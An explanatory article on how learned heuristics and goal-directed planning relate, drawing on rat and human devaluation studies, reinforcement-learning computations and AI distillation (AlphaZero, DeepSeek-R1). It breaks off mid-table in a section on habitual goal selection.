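# How learned heuristics become goal-directed planning

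## What separates a habit from a goal-directed action?

A habit is a response that a familiar cue triggers, whether or not the response still leads to anything the agent wants. A goal-directed action is one an agent chooses because it expects the action to bring about an outcome it currently wants. A woman who changes jobs and drives halfway to her old office on the first morning is acting out of habit. If she then thinks about where each road leads and turns around, her action is goal-directed. Psychologists have debated the difference since the first half of the twentieth century, at first in rats and later in people. Artificial intelligence researchers have encountered it again in programs that learn from reward.

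Training by reward readily produces learned heuristics, which are rules of the form "in this situation, do that". An agent following such a rule acts without considering the consequences. Psychologists call a learned heuristic in an animal or a person a habit. An agent with only learned heuristics can do very well as long as the world stays as it was during training. It is harder to explain how such an agent could come to foresee outcomes and choose its actions because of them, and what goals it would then pursue.

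### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that deals with learning from reward. An *agent* is anything that takes in its situation and acts, such as a rat, a person or a chess program. Its *policy* is the rule that gives an action for each situation. *Reward* is a number for how good or bad the immediate result is, and *value* is the total reward the agent can expect from a situation or an action over the long run. A chess move that brings no immediate reward can still have a high value if it leads to a win ten moves later. A *world model* is the agent's internal representation of how its actions change its environment.

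In *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) call an action goal-directed when the agent knows how the action relates to its consequences and wants those consequences at the moment of choice. Either condition can fail without the other. A hungry rat that has not learned that a lever delivers food pellets cannot press it to get them. A full rat has no reason to press the lever, even if it knows what the lever does.

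Planning asks for more. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, treat plans as sequences of possible future actions, and they count an agent as planning if it meets three conditions:

- it forms plans;
- it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
- the plans influence what it does.

Each condition rules out something that might be mistaken for planning. A driver on a memorised route has a sequence of actions in her head, but she is not evaluating it. A chess player may work out a good continuation and then, short of time, play the first move that comes to mind. He has formed and evaluated a plan, but it made no difference to his action. A rat that presses a lever once because it wants a pellet acts for a goal, but a single press is hardly a plan.

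Earlier definitions of planning in reinforcement learning also required an explicit world model that the agent can search before it acts. MuZero, a game-playing program, is the usual example. It searches a model of its environment for the actions with the best long-run consequences. Bush and colleagues drop this requirement because they wanted to ask whether a network without an explicit model could still plan. They require only that the agent predict the consequences of future actions, by whatever method. The looser definition seems justified, even though it means that researchers must examine a network's internal workings, not just its design, to tell whether it plans.

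### The devaluation test

Habits and goal-directed actions usually look the same. When a hungry rat presses a lever that delivers food, it may press because it expects the food, or because the sight of the lever triggers pressing. The stimulus-response theorists who dominated early twentieth-century psychology thought that this kind of triggering could explain learned behaviour in general. In their view, experience strengthens a connection between a stimulus and a response.

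Edward Tolman, their best-known opponent, held that a rat in a maze learns a map of it. One result in his favour was latent learning, in which rats that had explored a maze without finding a reward later learned the way to one faster than rats new to the maze. But maze results are hard to interpret because, as Dolan and Dayan point out, an experimenter can hardly control what a moving animal sees, and navigation may depend on specialised mechanisms for geometry that have little to do with choice in general.

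Experiments with a lever avoid both problems. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated within each session. The experimenters then devalued one of the foods by conditioning an aversion to it, which researchers commonly do by pairing the food with an injection of lithium chloride, a salt that makes the animal sick. One group learned to dislike the food they had worked for, while the control group learned to dislike the free food. All the rats then went back to the lever, which no longer delivered food. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the controls.

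The free food allowed Adams and Dickinson to give every rat an aversion to one of the two foods it had eaten. If they had compared sick rats with healthy ones instead, general malaise could have explained the drop in pressing. A later test, in which the rats could learn to respond for food again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so the controls had not kept pressing merely because their aversion was weak.

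Illness had never followed a press, so devaluing the food would not have weakened a simple association between the lever and pressing. The rats must have had some representation of which food the lever produced and applied their new dislike of that food to the lever. Psychologists now use the same procedure to identify habits, which long practice can produce. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes the sign of a habit, which is that the rat keeps pressing for a pellet it would reject if offered.

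The lever must deliver nothing during the test so that the experimenter can tell a rat that foresees the bad outcome from one that has just suffered it. If the lever still delivered pellets, a rat with the aversion would press, get something it now finds disgusting, and soon press less. An animal made up entirely of habits could do the same, because this is ordinary learning from a bad result. *Stimulus control of habits*, a study of rats with two levers, reports results both with and without food. While no food came, rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed about as often as rats without one, so their pressing was classed as habit. Once pressing produced pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less. If the researchers had run only the rewarded test, they would have seen a clear effect of devaluation and could have mistaken the same animals for goal-directed.

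Tests of this kind can also raise the value of an outcome. Dolan and Dayan describe thirsty rats that pressed a lever for either water or a sodium solution while they did not need salt. When the experimenters later deprived them of salt, the rats that had worked for the sodium solution pressed harder than the others, even though the lever now delivered neither liquid. They had learned about the solution's taste before it affected how much the solution was worth to them. Another test keeps the outcome's value the same but delivers the food just as often without a press as with one. A goal-directed animal then presses less, because pressing no longer gains it anything.

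### Two ways to compute what a press is worth

Reinforcement learning offers a computation for each kind of control. *Model-free learning* estimates from experienced reward how good each action is, without building a world model. In its simplest form the agent keeps one number, Q, for each action in each situation and adjusts it after every try:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. The difference r − Q is the prediction error, the gap between the reward received and the reward expected. The agent closes a fraction α of that gap each time. When reward comes only after several actions, the agent still learns at each step, by adding the stored value of the next step to any reward already received and learning from the sum. Q is a *cached value*, a stored estimate that only further experience can change.

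*Model-based learning* acquires a world model, and the agent computes the value of an action from it at the moment of choice:

value of an action = Σ P(outcome | action) × present worth of the outcome

The sum runs over all the outcomes the action might have. P(outcome | action) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and the world model supplies it. The worth is how much the agent values the outcome now.

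Suppose a lever always yields sugar worth 10, and a rat starts with Q = 0 and learns at a rate of α = 0.1. Each press closes a tenth of the gap between Q and 10, so Q rises to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71. After n presses Q equals 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which puts the cached value at about 9.95 after 50 presses. A model-based rat that knows what the lever does instead multiplies the probability of sugar by its value and gets 1 × 10 = 10. The two values are almost the same, so both rats press the lever as long as nothing changes.

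Now an experimenter makes the sugar worthless to the rat while it is away from the lever. The model-based value drops to 1 × 0 = 0 before the rat presses again. The cached value stays at 9.95, because it updates only when the rat presses. If a second lever yields a food worth 3, the model-based rat switches to it immediately, while the model-free rat keeps pressing the first.

The formula also explains more precisely why the lever delivers nothing during the test. With r at 0 for every rat, the cached value falls from 9.95 to 8.95 after one press and 8.06 after two, whether or not a model-free rat still likes sugar. Any difference between the groups at the start of the test must come from something other than the cache. If the lever delivered sugar, the cached value would stay near 10 for rats that like it and fall toward 0 for the others, so even two groups of purely model-free rats would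 differ after a handful of presses.

Even a smarter model-free rat couldn't connect the spoiled sugar with its stored values. Sharpe and Schoenbaum (2018) describe cached value as an idea of how good a reward is, without any knowledge of which reward it was or what it tasted like, so nothing in the stored 9.95 links it to sugar.

Given all this, one might wonder why any agent would bother with cached values. They are cheap. Kool et al. (2018) note that an agent can retrieve them quickly, and that the price is inflexibility when the task changes. Model-based computation gets expensive as soon as the outcome of one action is a situation that calls for another. Savalia, Shukla and Bapi (2016), in *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing*, give the general formula for that case:

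V(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) is the value of the present situation s, and T is the probability that action a leads from s to the next situation s′. R is the reward for that transition, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. To find V(s), the agent must also work out V(s′), which depends on the values of the situations after it, and so on down a branching tree. With four possible moves at each step, there are 1,048,576 sequences of ten moves, whereas an agent that has cached the value needs only one look-up.

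### Why the two pairs of terms do not coincide

"Habitual" and "goal-directed" describe behaviour under a test, whereas "model-free" and "model-based" describe computations. Many authors treat "habitual" and "model-free" as synonyms, and "goal-directed" and "model-based" as synonyms, because in the lever example a model-free learner keeps pressing after devaluation, as an animal with a habit does, and a model-based learner stops. But more than one computation can produce the same behaviour, so the terms in each pair aren't synonyms.

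Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, propose a mechanism for habit that doesn't involve values. Their agent tends to repeat whatever it has often done in a situation, regardless of the outcome. Its behaviour would count as habit under the devaluation test because it is insensitive to devaluation, but it is not doing model-free reinforcement learning, since it doesn't estimate reward. They place both model-free and model-based computation on the goal-directed side, because both use expected value.

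They also cite evidence from the brain. Researchers can push an animal toward habit or toward goal-directed action by inactivating particular regions, but signals of model-free and model-based computation appear in largely overlapping regions, most of which are needed for goal-directed behaviour. This makes it harder to equate habit with model-free computation and goal-directed action with model-based computation, although not all findings agree. Dolan and Dayan report a brain-imaging study in which activity in one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, followed planned values, while activity in another part followed the cached values of well-practised choices.

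Daw and colleagues devised a separate test for the computations. A person makes a first choice that leads to one pair of options 70 per cent of the time and to another pair 30 per cent of the time, while the alternative first choice reverses these odds. The person then chooses within the pair and may win money. Trials where a rare transition ends in a win distinguish the two kinds of learner. A model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat its first choice because reward followed it, whereas a model-based learner becomes less likely to repeat it because the other first choice leads to the winning pair more often. If the best option in the usual pair is now worth 0.4 and the best in the rare pair 0.6, repeating the choice is worth 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46, and switching is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54.

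People turn out to do some of each. Modellers therefore fit a weight ω to each person, with ω = 1 for someone purely model-based and ω = 0 for someone purely model-free:

Q = ω × Q(model-based) + (1 − ω) × Q(model-free)

Friedel, Koch and colleagues (2014), in *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, gave this task and a devaluation test to the same eighteen men. In the devaluation test, the men ate chocolate pudding or tomato soup until they refused more, then chose between symbols that had earlier earned them chocolate milk or tomato juice. Those who chose in a more model-based way in the money task also tended to avoid the devalued food. This would be expected if both tests measure the same thing, but the evidence is weak because the devaluation data came from only fourteen of the men.

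The definition of habit combines two properties that can occur separately: a cue triggers the response, and the response is insensitive to the current value of its outcome. In *Motivational control of habits*, Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025) taught 41 people which company emblem went with which fictitious currency, and separately which button earned which currency. Seeing an emblem then made people press the button for the matching currency more, though the emblem and button had never appeared together in training. Many researchers regard this effect as habitual, yet it disappeared for an emblem when the experimenters declared its currency worthless. Eder and colleagues take seriously the possibility that people can often override a cued response but only sometimes have enough reason to. In an earlier experiment with spoiled lemonade, the cue lost its effect only when participants had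 to drink the lemonade straight after the test.

Insensitivity to devaluation is weaker evidence of a habit than sensitivity is of goal-directed action. If a rat stops pressing an unrewarded lever because the food has been devalued, it must have used some knowledge of the outcome. Continued pressing may reflect a habit, or the devaluation may have been too mild to affect behavior.

The term "model-free" can also mislead when applied to artificial agents. It usually means that engineers trained a network with reward and no explicit world model, which doesn't determine what the network learned to compute. A network trained this way might contain only learned heuristics, or it might have learned to predict and compare outcomes because doing so earned more reward. Its behaviour in familiar situations would not show which, just as a rat's pressing before devaluation does not show whether the action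 is habitual or goal-directed, so AI systems need a test comparable to devaluation.

### From cached values to aims

Most experiments on animals and people have studied how goal-directed actions become habits. The reverse change is more puzzling. An agent that has only learned heuristics lacks both factors in the model-based formula: the probabilities it needs to predict what its actions lead to, and the values of those outcomes.

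An agent can learn the probabilities from experience even without reward, as Tolman's rats did. Learning what each outcome is worth is less straightforward. A cached value of 9.95 for pressing records that pressing went well, but not what was good about it. In training, the press, the click of the dispenser, the taste of sugar and the full stomach always came together, so the same number would fit an agent that cared about any of them. If the agent begins to plan and can get the click without the sugar, or the sugar without the press, its choice will depend on which of these it has come to value as an outcome. An explanation therefore has to cover both how an agent can get from learned heuristics to planning and what it then aims at.

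## Why does practice turn planning into habit, and can control pass back?

Practice can make a goal-directed action habitual. Rats moderately trained to press a lever for food press less after experimenters devalue the food, but rats given much longer training, which psychologists call overtraining, keep pressing. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) credits Dickinson and colleagues with first showing this.

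It isn't obvious why overtraining has this effect, since an overtrained rat has had the most opportunity to learn what the lever does. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, describe the most influential account. At first, an association between the action and its outcome controls pressing. Meanwhile, an association between the stimulus and the response strengthens until it outweighs the action-outcome association and controls pressing instead. This account describes the change but doesn't explain why an animal that can foresee an outcome would stop using that ability.

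The reward schedule matters as well as the amount of practice. On a ratio schedule, a rat gets food after a certain number of lever presses, so pressing faster earns more food. On an interval schedule, it gets food for the first press after a certain time has passed, so pressing faster gains very little. De Wit and colleagues note that interval schedules make animals less sensitive to devaluation.

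### When planning is worth the trouble

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) proposes that the brain computes both model-based and cached values, tracks how uncertain each is, and acts on the less uncertain one.

Early in training, this favours planning. A rat that knows the lever yields sugar can use that knowledge immediately, while a cached value becomes accurate only after many presses. If several actions lead to the reward, the value must also spread back from the last action to the first. The cached value is therefore still a poor guide after a few dozen trials.

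Both estimates improve with more practice, but planning has a source of error that practice doesn't remove. An animal searching a long tree of possibilities has to cut branches short and hold intermediate results in memory, which adds noise every time. Eventually the cached value becomes more certain than the planned estimate and controls behavior. If an experimenter then devalues the food, the cached value is wrong, but its uncertainty is still low because that uncertainty depends on past experience with the lever.

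This account also predicts which actions should be less likely to become habits. A rat puts its head into the food tray just before eating, so it only has to plan one step ahead, which adds little noise. Planning should therefore remain more reliable than habit for this action, and Daw, Niv and Dayan point to experiments in which overtrained rats still visited the tray less after devaluation.

A drawback is that the planner has to do its work before anyone can compare the results, so the agent saves no time by having a habit. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, instead treat the time spent on planning as a cost. The agent plans when

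expected gain from a better choice > average reward per second × seconds spent planning

Suppose a rat earns two pellets a minute and needs three seconds to plan, so it forgoes 0.1 pellets each time it plans. Early in training, planning might have a 30 per cent chance of revealing that the other lever is better by two pellets. The expected gain is then 0.6 pellets, so the rat should plan. After hundreds of presses, that chance might be 1 per cent. The expected gain is then 0.02 pellets, and the rat does better by acting on its cached values.

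Both accounts explain why ordinary overtraining turns planning into habit, but they give different reasons. Daw, Niv and Dayan argue that a practised animal stops relying on planning because planning has become less accurate than habit. Keramati and colleagues argue that planning can remain more accurate and still not be worth the delay. Neither account requires the animal to lose its world model, so control could in principle return to planning.

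### The two-step task

A devaluation test measures behaviour only after training has ended. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) point out in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* that it therefore can't show how the behaviour was learned, or whether an animal keeps responding because its habit is strong or because its planning is weak. The two-step task, which Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, tracks learning trial by trial.

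In this task, each first choice leads to its usual state 70 per cent of the time and to a rare one 30 per cent of the time. The two kinds of learner respond differently only after a rare transition, because only a model-based learner considers which choice is more likely to lead back to the same state:

| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual state, win | repeats the choice | repeats the choice |
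| Usual state, no win | switches | switches |
| Rare state, win | repeats the choice | switches |
| Rare state, no win | switches | repeats the choice |

Daw and colleagues found that activity in the ventral striatum, which responds to prediction errors, reflected both model-free and model-based predictions, in about the proportions that best explained people's choices. They had expected it to follow model-free predictions alone. The result makes it harder to believe that two separate systems each do their own learning.

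Gillan and colleagues combined the task with devaluation. In their first experiment, 90 people played two interleaved games online, one for gold coins and one for silver. Each coin was worth 25 cents and each choice cost one cent. After 200 trials, the experimenters told the players that the container for one colour was full, so more coins of that colour would earn them nothing. The players then had ten chances to respond in each game without seeing the results. Someone playing for the money should have stopped responding in the game with the worthless coins, because each choice still cost a cent.

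Players who had learned in a more model-based way were better at stopping after devaluation. In the statistical model, players whose sensitivity to devaluation was one standard deviation above average showed about twice the average model-based effect, while those one standard deviation below average showed none. Players' reliance on model-free learning didn't predict whether they stopped.

The first experiment had a possible flaw. Players could see which coin was at stake from the colour of the screen border, so they could have worked out that playing was pointless without using anything they had learned about the choices. Gillan and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 95 people, in which each of two choices usually led to a different colour of coin. For the last 50 training trials, one colour paid off 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and people came to choose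 the better one on 72 per cent of trials. The experimenters then made the better colour worthless. Again, the more model-based learners were more likely to switch to the coin that still had value, and the model-free measure did not predict switching.

If strong cached values had kept people responding, the model-free measure should have predicted their persistence. The results fit better with the idea that people persisted because they weren't planning. They don't show that planning prevents habits, because the experimenters measured how much people planned but did not control it, and a third factor might have affected both planning and persistence. *Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions* (Sjoerds, Dietrich and colleagues, 2016) found only a weak correlation between model-based choice and sensitivity to devaluation in 28 people, and cognitive abilities such as visual short-term memory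 seemed to account for part of it.

The two-step task may not even measure what it appears to measure. *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2020) argues that people who misunderstand the task can look partly model-free even when they are planning. For example, someone might believe that one of the first-stage symbols is unlucky and lowers the chance of a win. That person is planning with a wrong model of the task, but the standard analysis can classify the resulting choices as a mixture of model-based and model-free learning. When people received fuller instructions, with a story that explained the rare transitions, their choices became mostly model-based.

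Gillan and colleagues let participants start only after they had answered all seven questions of a comprehension test correctly, and the number of failed attempts didn't account for the link with devaluation. But a participant could pass the test and still hold a false belief that none of the questions covered.

Low model-based scores could also reflect a sensible decision not to plan. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, a 2022 analysis of several two-step datasets, notes that people gain little from planning in the original version of the task. By Keramati and colleagues' rule, they would have little reason to spend time on it. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) raises the possibility that people choose whole sequences of actions. Someone who wins after "left, then top" may repeat the sequence. That repetition looks like the effect of a cached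 value for "left", even if the person picked the sequence for its expected outcome.

### The trouble with making habits in people

Although people have habits, for years only one experiment had shown that overtraining produces them. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) had people press keys for M&Ms or corn chips for either one day or three, then eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

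De Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce such an effect. In their first experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists, with either 2 or 33 training trials for each warning signal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist. Pressing for that wrist fell by an average of 74 percentage points, compared with 2 for the other wrist. Longer training made no clear difference. In a version with unpleasant noises, 72 people had 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal. The group with the most training was, if anything, more sensitive to devaluation than the middle group.

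In the third experiment, 43 people had each seen some signals 32 times and others 160 times. They did about equally well with both, even though the test gave them only a second to respond to each signal. The last two experiments repeated Tricomi and colleagues' procedure in New York and Amsterdam. In New York, the three-day group averaged 8,642 presses during training and the one-day group averaged 1,897, but both groups cut back on the unwanted snack to a similar degree. The Amsterdam experiment showed no overtraining effect either.

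Two later research teams, led by Pool and by Gera, also failed to replicate the effect but interpreted the failure differently. Most of their participants didn't adjust to devaluation after just one day of training, so the teams suggested that habits form too quickly in this task for two more days of training to make a difference.

*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of those people never had a habit. Someone who is full of M&Ms may still want to win some for later, or may press just to have something to do. The devaluation would then have failed, and the experimenter would record goal-directed pressing as a habit.

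To test this, they replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that earned real money. After one or three days of training, they told participants that one of the two would now reduce their payment. Of the 107 participants, 71 fell into a group that clearly cut back on the costly item, and most of the others cut back somewhat. That group included a higher proportion of the participants trained for three days (40 of 52) than of those trained for one (31 of 55). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone forms a habit on the first day.

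People who still rated the devalued item as pleasant were also less likely to change their behaviour. The correlation between the effectiveness of the devaluation and the change in pressing was 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found correlations of 0.20 and 0.28 when they reanalysed the data from Pool's and Gera's teams. These correlations are modest, so weak devaluation probably explains only some of the apparent habits. The experiment also had no group that ate to fullness, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference from earlier studies came from better devaluation and how much from using money instead of food. Still, the results give good reason to doubt that continued pressing in the snack experiments shows a habit.

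Overtraining does affect people's responses when they have to respond quickly. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned which response went with each of four stimuli, practising for either one session or four days. The experimenters then changed the correct response for two of the stimuli. The people who had practised longer gave the old response by mistake more often, but only on trials that gave them very little time to prepare.

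This suggests that practice does build habits in people, and that a habitual response is ready before a planned one. People can usually stop the habitual response if they have a moment longer. Most devaluation tests let people respond at their own pace, so habits are unlikely to show up in them. But the lack of time pressure doesn't explain why overtrained rats keep pressing, since their tests are also unhurried. Differences in training may partly explain it. As de Wit and colleagues point out, the successful rat experiments trained a single response for a single reward, while several of the human experiments made people choose between responses.

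### What gives control back to planning

In rats, a habit can turn back into a goal-directed action without any new training in planning. Bouton's review reports that rats that had been pressing out of habit respond to devaluation again after they are moved to a different context or given an unexpected reward. Bouton concludes that habit learning inhibits goal-directed control in a particular context but does not erase it. He also reports that habits fail to develop when the animal can't predict the reward well, and suggests that animals stop attending to an action once its result no longer surprises them. This fits both accounts of shared control, since a surprise suggests that the cached value may be wrong.

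For people, an incentive may help. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* (Ceceli, Myers and Tricomi, 2020) avoided having to create a habit in the laboratory by using one that people already have, going on green and stopping on red. Participants saw traffic lights for 0.4 seconds each and pressed a key for one colour but not for the other. They were better at holding back when red meant stop than when green did. With blue and purple lights, it made no difference which colour meant stop.

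The experimenters then tried to disrupt the habit. Halfway through the task, before the colours swapped roles, they showed some participants their score so far. The score alone didn't help people hold back on green, although it did help them press on red. In another experiment, they added a surprise five-dollar bonus and told participants they had earned it by performing well. The swap made people clearly worse at holding back without the score and bonus, but with them the drop was smaller and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.067).

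Ceceli and colleagues call this breaking a habit, which may be too strong. Each group had only 25 people, and no group received the money without the score. The bonus may have made people try harder to override an association that was still there. Even so, the result shows that motivation can affect how much a very old habit controls behaviour.

Eder and colleagues tested an explanation of this kind, the theory of the expected value of control. It holds that people override a habitual response when the benefit outweighs the effort, and that a brain region called the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex weighs the two. In the researchers' emblem experiment, cues stopped influencing people's choices when the matching currency became worthless, so the theory predicted more activity in this region when those cues appeared. Activity went down instead. People seem to have taken the currency's new value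 into account without having to suppress an impulse, so control can apparently return to goals without a conflict between two systems.

### Between caching and planning

In 1991 the computer scientist Richard Sutton described Dyna, in which an agent learns both cached values and a world model. Between real actions, the agent uses the model to imagine actions and their results, and updates its cached values as though the results had really happened. This lets it improve those values without new real experience, and act on them without a fresh search each time.

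Suppose the rat from the earlier example has a cached value of 9.95 for pressing, a learning rate of 0.1, and new knowledge that sugar is worthless. Each imagined press lowers the value by a tenth of its current value. After 22 imagined presses it is below 1, although the rat hasn't touched the lever. When the rat next sees the lever, it can choose correctly as fast as it would act from habit. If the experimenter tests it before it has imagined any presses, it will behave like an ordinary model-free learner. *Retrospective revaluation in sequential decision making* (Gershman, Markman and Otto, 2014) reported experiments on people that fit this arrangement, in which a model-based system trains the model-free system that then makes the choices.

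The successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, instead caches predictions about future situations. For each situation s, the agent stores M(s, s′), the number of times it expects to visit each later situation s′, with later visits counting for less. It stores separately how rewarding each situation is. The value of being in s is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

where the sum runs over all situations s′, and R(s′) is the reward in each. Say the left lever leads to sugar worth 10 and the right lever to pellets worth 3, with M equal to 0.9 in both cases. The left lever is worth 9 and the right lever 2.7. If the sugar becomes worthless, the left lever's value drops to 0 at once and the rat switches, without searching through any sequence of future events.

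The same rat would do badly if the experimenter swapped the two foods without changing their values. Even if the rat saw that sugar now came from the right dispenser, its stored predictions would still link the left lever to sugar until it learned new ones from experience. A planner that had updated its world model would switch immediately. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad et al., 2017) found that people adjusted better to changes in reward than to changes in which situation led to which. A purely model-based learner should handle both equally well, and a learner with only cached values should handle neither.

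This complicates the devaluation test, because a rat that stops pressing could be using cached predictions without having formed or compared any plans. To distinguish cached predictions from planning, an experimenter has to change what an action leads to, as well as what the outcome is worth.

### Training a fast policy on the results of search

Engineers deliberately turn planning into something like habit. They run a slow search, record its results, and train a network to produce those results in a single step. They call this amortisation, because the agent does the heavy computation during training and then reuses the results many times.

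AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, is the classic example of practice turning planning into habit. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver et al., 2018) describes the method. AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. During training, the program runs 800 simulations before each move, following lines of play that the network rates highly. The program then trains the network to predict the share of simulations that began with each move. If the network gave a move a probability of 10 per cent and 480 of the 800 simulations began with it, the new target is 60 per cent. The improved network guides later searches to better lines of play, which produce better targets for the network.

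The network doesn't learn everything the search can do. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Even without search, the network played at about the level of the earlier AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion.

The network and the search would respond differently to a change of goal. If the rules of chess changed so that the checkmated player won, the network would keep producing the old winning moves, much as an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever. Search would help only in lines that reached the end of the game, where it could recognise the new result. In all other lines it would depend on the network's estimate of who was winning, which would still reflect the old rules. A planner that relies on cached values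 can therefore keep pursuing the goal those values were trained on.

Developers of language models now use a similar method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems in long written reasoning. The company then trained smaller models to imitate about 800,000 of the resulting examples, without reinforcement learning. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 per cent of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 47 per cent for a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained directly with reinforcement learning. Imitation saved the smaller models the trial and error of discovering how to reason, but they still have to write out their reasoning for each problem before they answer.

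Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the reasoning as well, in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*. They had a language model answer questions by slow methods, such as rephrasing the question first, and then trained the same model to give the resulting answers immediately. This worked for several methods but failed for mathematical word problems that the model had solved step by step, probably because each problem has its own intermediate results, which the model can't do without.

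## How do habits come to set people's goals and intentions?

Overtraining and distillation both make planning more automatic. But habits also shape planning, since what people have often done, and how it turned out, affects what they later set out to do.

Habits usually supply a way to reach a goal that a person already has. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe a professor who, out of habit, heads for an entrance he knows is closed, then turns toward an open door. He wanted to get into his building all along, and the habit supplied only the route.

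A stronger claim is that a habit can supply the goal itself. Psychologists and philosophers have described several ways this might happen. A person can learn what her automatic movements cause and later make them to get that result. Past reward can determine which goal she adopts. Something she used to do only as a means can become worth doing for its own sake. She can also observe her own behaviour and conclude that she must have wanted its result.

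### Learning what a movement brings about

William James argued in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that nobody can perform a movement voluntarily the first time. To will a movement, people need an idea of it, which they can get only by making the movement and noticing what happens. The movement must therefore first occur as a reflex or by chance. James describes a small child at a railway station who burst out crying and ran to him when an express train thundered past. James had no doubt that the child was almost as surprised by his own behaviour as by the train. After several such reactions, a child would know what to expect of himself, and people can make a movement on purpose only if they can foresee it.

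A person's memory of a movement includes its effects, both how it felt in the muscles and what it changed in the world, such as the sound of a piano key. James held that thinking of these effects is enough to produce the movement, unless a conflicting thought prevents it. Psychologists call this the ideomotor account of action. James's best-known example is getting out of bed in an unheated room. A man can lie there for an hour telling himself to get up while the thought of the cold holds him back. Then his mind wanders to the day ahead, he forgets the cold, and he finds that he has got up.

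James thought that practice changes which effects of a movement a person has to think about. A beginner attends to how the movement feels, but an expert needs only to think of the result. For example, a man thinks that he must change his shirt, and his fingers are already at the buttons. The movements have become automatic, but the thought of the result still starts them.

Elsner and Hommel (2001), in *Effect anticipation and action control*, tested a two-phase version of this account in four experiments. Each began with an acquisition phase, in which people pressed a left or right key. One key produced a low tone and the other a high tone, but the tones were irrelevant to the task. In the test phase, the tone came before the press. People who had to answer each tone with a particular key responded faster when that key had produced the tone earlier. Kiesel and Hoffmann (2004) describe a second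 version of the test, in which the tone only signalled that people should choose a key, and people tended to choose the one that had produced the tone.

A habit in the usual sense doesn't explain this result, because each tone followed a press during the acquisition phase, so nobody had practised pressing a key in response to a tone. People must have formed an association that also works backwards, from the effect to the action. In later experiments, the same researchers found no such association when the tone came more than a second after the press. Ideomotor learning may therefore explain how people come to aim at immediate effects, such as a sound or a light, but it is less promising for delayed ones, such as next month's salary.

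The experiments also don't show that anyone came to want anything. Nobody had a reason to want a low tone, and the experimenters played it instead of waiting for people to aim for it. James's account has the same gap. He writes that after dinner, deep in conversation, he would keep eating nuts and raisins because he saw them and had a passing thought of eating them. Dolan and Dayan define an action as goal-directed only if the agent wants the outcome when choosing it. James wasn't hungry, so eating the raisins may not qualify, even though an idea of the outcome caused it.

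An association from effect to action is still useful to a planner because it lets the planner start from a result and find a movement that produces it. But something else has to determine which results the planner pursues.

### When past reward chooses the goal

In *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, Dezfouli and Balleine (2013) proposed that a goal-directed process chooses among single actions and whole habitual sequences, and that a chosen sequence then runs to its end, much as in James's shirt example. If so, someone who makes a habitual first choice in a two-stage task should also make a habitual second choice, because both belong to one sequence. People's choices and reaction times fitted this prediction.

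In *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, Cushman and Morris (2015) proposed that people cache values for goals as well as for actions. When pursuing a goal leads to reward, the goal's cached value rises by the same kind of rule that raises the value of pressing a lever. The person adopts the goal with the highest cached value and then plans how to reach it.

Picking goals by cached value would save a great deal of computation. Suppose an agent has 50 possible goals and must search 1,000 action sequences to find the best way to reach each one. It would have to search 50,000 sequences if it planned for every goal before choosing one, but only 1,000 if it first picked a goal by cached value.

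A habit of choosing a goal is hard to distinguish from a habit of choosing an action, since someone who pursues the same goal usually repeats the same action. Cushman and Morris separated the two with a variant of the two-step task. Two of the four numbered options usually led to a blue screen and the other two to a red one, but every option had the same small chance of leading to a green screen instead.

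Suppose a player chooses option 1 to reach the blue screen, but lands on the green screen and wins money there. On the next trial, option 1 isn't available. She has to choose between option 2, which usually leads to blue, and option 4, which usually leads to red.

| What the player learns | Effect of the win | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
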